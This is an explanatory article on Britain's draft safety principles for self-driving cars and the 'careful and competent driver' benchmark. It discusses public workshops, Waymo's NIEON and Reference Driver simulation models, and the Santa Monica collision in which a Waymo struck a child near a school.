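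The department also commissioned six workshops, in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 37.9% of participants considered the benchmark reasonable before the workshops and 72.6% afterwards. The sample of 84 was not meant to represent the country. The rise also depended on how the benchmark was explained. Participants viewed it more favourably when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard, and a graph presented it as a "golden standard".

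Participants disagreed about how much higher the standard was. One thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others put the standard at the top 5%. The researchers recommend defining it as the level of the very best drivers, but the draft principles do not go that far. Some people who approved of the benchmark may therefore have had a stricter one in mind than the government proposes.

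Drivers in Leicester suggested "considerate" as a third word for the standard, though they thought a driver could confuse people by being too polite. Drivers in general expected considerate, human-like behaviour, while a few participants wanted the cars to behave in an obviously automated way so that people could tell them apart. In Norfolk, drivers wanted a self-driving car to understand headlight flashes, to cross road markings when safety required it and not to frustrate others with excessive caution. They worried that rigid obedience to the rules would provoke unsafe driving. Non-drivers from the same area wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly, except to avoid an accident. A company could usually satisfy both groups, but not when its car is stuck behind a slow tractor on a road with a solid line.

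The consultation was due to run until September 2026. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that, subject to the consultation's outcome, the government would seek parliamentary approval for the final statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood, 2026).

### The same phrase at the United Nations

A United Nations regulation on automated driving sets almost the same standard, requiring an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The UN had not yet adopted the regulation when the British consultation opened, and the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

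The UN regulation would govern a vehicle's technical approval, including how the manufacturer manages safety, tests the system and argues that it poses no unreasonable risk. The British principles concern the later decision to let a car drive itself on British roads. The two texts share a phrase, to which the Act adds a second aim, safer roads overall.

One reason the department gives for not setting a higher standard is that shared wording makes it easier for a company to sell the same car in several countries. But a careful driver in Naples may pull out into a gap that would alarm people in Norwich. If assessors in both cities apply "careful and competent" properly, the same software could pass in one and fail in the other, which seems to be the intent of Principle 10.

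### From NIEON to the Reference Driver

An examiner can watch a car drive for an hour but can't safely test how it reacts when a child steps in front of it. Engineers test that in simulation, where they compare the car with a simulated human driver. Waymo introduced its first such model in 2022 and called it NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This driver is sober, awake and always looking at the road ahead. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that nobody drives like that all the time.

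NIEON is mainly a model of when a person would react. Older methods often assumed a fixed reaction time, measured from a signal such as a brake light. In NIEON, reaction time starts when events violate the driver's expectations, and the modelled driver reacts quickly to a danger that develops suddenly and more slowly to one that develops gradually. A separate model then simulates the braking or swerving.

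Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's software and NIEON in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and cut the risk by 84%. Waymo had already published the same figures in 2022, so they describe old software. Waymo's software avoided only two more collisions than NIEON, but it left a lower risk of serious injury in all 16 conflicts.

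These simulations began once a conflict existed, so Scanlon and colleagues' comparison with NIEON covers only escaping from conflicts, which they distinguish from staying out of them. In Waymo's earlier study of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn.

Waymo developed its newer model, the Reference Driver, with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) describes the model. It simulates a driver's whole response, including the choice of what to do, and repeats the following steps several times a second.

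**Seeing.** The simulated driver doesn't receive the other car's exact position and speed. It has to infer them from how large the car looks and how fast that size is growing. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the visual angle grows at a rate of roughly

w · v / d²

At the same closing speed, a car twice as far away appears to grow a quarter as fast. The simulated driver does not notice growth below a certain rate, and this kind of threshold is one reason people are slow to realise that a distant car is braking.

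To predict what another car will do, the model generates many possible paths for it and treats those that break a rule or norm as less likely. For example, an oncoming car will probably stay in its lane. Once it has left the lane, the model relies less on the assumption that it will follow rules and norms.

**Accumulating surprise.** The simulated driver has a current plan, usually to carry on. At each step the model works out how badly that plan now fits the driver's preferences, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane and not braking hard. It adds the result to a running total:

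new total = old total + λ × (how bad the current plan looks)

Here λ sets how quickly concern builds up. Surprise now depends on whether an event threatens the driver's plan, rather than only on how improbable an action is, as in the earlier measure. A strange car in a distant lane therefore adds little. Suppose the threshold for making a new plan is 1 and the model updates every fifth of a second. A looming crash that adds 0.4 each time triggers a new plan after 0.6 seconds, while a vague threat that adds 0.1 takes two seconds.

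**Choosing a manoeuvre.** When the total reaches the threshold, the model samples a limited number of new plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating. It picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", a score that is lower when a plan is likely to lead to what the driver wants or to information that reduces uncertainty. If the new plan is to brake, the simulated foot takes 0.2 seconds to change pedals.

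In one of the published simulations, two cars were travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move its foot. It covered 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds but stopped in time.

### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit two kinds of emergency, then tried it on a third without changing anything.

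| Emergency | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | Published studies | Reacted later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was more urgent, as people do |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | Simulator in Leeds, 21–22 responses per version | Usually swerved the same way as people and crashed in the same version, but the timing of its steering differed |
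| Car pulls out at a junction (not used for tuning) | Simulator in Guelph, Canada, 26 responses per version | Typical reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds of people's |

The comparison includes crashes by design. When the oncoming car headed for them at a medium angle, most participants in Leeds collided with it, and the model did so in 82% of runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%. At the Canadian junction, the model often hit a car that turned out without stopping. It avoided every such crash when the researchers removed its gradual build-up of surprise, and nearly every one when they removed its expectation that other drivers will follow the rules.

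Ordinary driving depends heavily on that expectation. Without it, the simulated driver drove far too timidly in normal traffic, because it had to prepare for everything another car could physically do. A self-driving car has to strike the same balance between trusting other drivers and being too cautious to move, but it can react faster when that trust is misplaced.

In its announcement, Waymo presents the Reference Driver as a benchmark for careful and competent driving. The experiments show that the model responds to emergencies much as the people in the simulators did, but not that those people were careful and competent. The model leaves out distraction, but attention is only part of being careful. Distraction may explain some of the human crashes at the Canadian junction, where about a tenth of participants collided without any noticeable reaction.

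Waymo also says the model can represent a driver who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. That claim has some basis, because the model grew out of an earlier one that dealt with routine driving past things that block the driver's view. But the main tests all begin with another car doing something dangerous. Schumann and colleagues list other limits: the other car never responds to the simulated driver, and the model would need more ways to perceive movement across its path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

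### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

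The car braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo attributed the 14 mph figure only to "our peer-reviewed model". That was probably NIEON, which represents an attentive driver. The journal did not accept the Reference Driver paper until May.

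If both drivers braked equally hard, at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean the human started braking about a quarter of a second later. That delay is believable, and it matters, because a car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as one at 6. But the comparison assumes the human driver was also going 17 mph, the Waymo's speed, when the girl appeared, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

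If the Waymo had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. To stop from 15 mph, it would have had to fall by only 15² = 225. This holds however hard the car braked and however long it took to react, as long as both were the same at the lower speed.

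The table adds the human driver from Waymo's model. It assumes that the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to start braking, the human took a quarter of a second longer, and both then braked at 8 m/s².

| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo's reaction | Attentive human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Only just stops |

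On these assumptions, a person who had slowed to 13 mph would have done better than the Waymo did at 17, despite reacting more slowly. (In reality a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out, so the table shows how much margin the lower speed gives, and is not a reconstruction.)

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks a careful driver would have driven more slowly. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off and avoided a panic stop, or taken a different route. He also notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he writes that calling a crash unavoidable "can ring hollow" when the surroundings gave warning of the risk.

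However, the Waymo was already driving 8 mph below the speed limit, and being careful looks easy in hindsight. Participants in the British workshops tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the road incidents they discussed.

Koopman still has the better argument about what to measure, because there were warning signs before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, and what this one did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately, and its preliminary report of 3 March gives no probable cause.

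Researchers could test Koopman's claim by recording how fast people drive past that queue on school mornings. Following Principle 10, they would leave out anyone who was speeding or looking at a phone. If the remaining drivers mostly slowed to 12 mph, the Waymo was driving too fast by the standard of careful drivers, even though it obeyed the limit and reacted better than they would have. If they mostly drove at 17 mph, Koopman is holding the Waymo to a higher standard than that of a careful driver, which may be reasonable for a machine.

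### Outcome and manner

Waymo's claim about the impact speed relies on a standard of outcome (how often and how badly people get hurt), while NHTSA's question about caution concerns the manner of driving, whether or not anyone gets hurt. British law will use both kinds of standard. The behaviours will guide authorisation, and the government will report every year on how safe the cars have been.

Predictability requires a standard for how a car drives. A pedestrian at the kerb has to know what the car in front of her is about to do, and she can't predict that from its fleet's injury rate. A low injury rate also doesn't guarantee that the cars are easy to predict. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers, but other drivers still seem to hit them from behind about as often as they hit anyone else. A standard for how a car drives isn't enough for safety, though, because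 a car can brake early and gently for every pedestrian it detects and still fail to detect one.

A self-driving car can satisfy Principle 5 without driving like a human, as long as other road users understand its behaviour. For example, a car that always let others go first at a deadlocked junction could satisfy the principle once people had learned to expect this. But an examiner trained to assess human drivers might mark the same car down for hesitating. The assessment could then push companies towards human-like driving even where the principles allow something clearer.

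An examiner inside the car is also badly placed to judge its predictability. She can check that it braked early, but not whether the cyclist behind expected it to. The direct test is still to ask people outside the car what it will do next. As a first check, engineers could use the Reference Driver to drive the simulated cars around a self-driving car and record how often the model's measure of surprise reaches the threshold. They would first have to extend the published version to cover drivers who respond to one another, because behaviour is hardest to predict when two road users are each waiting to see what the other does.
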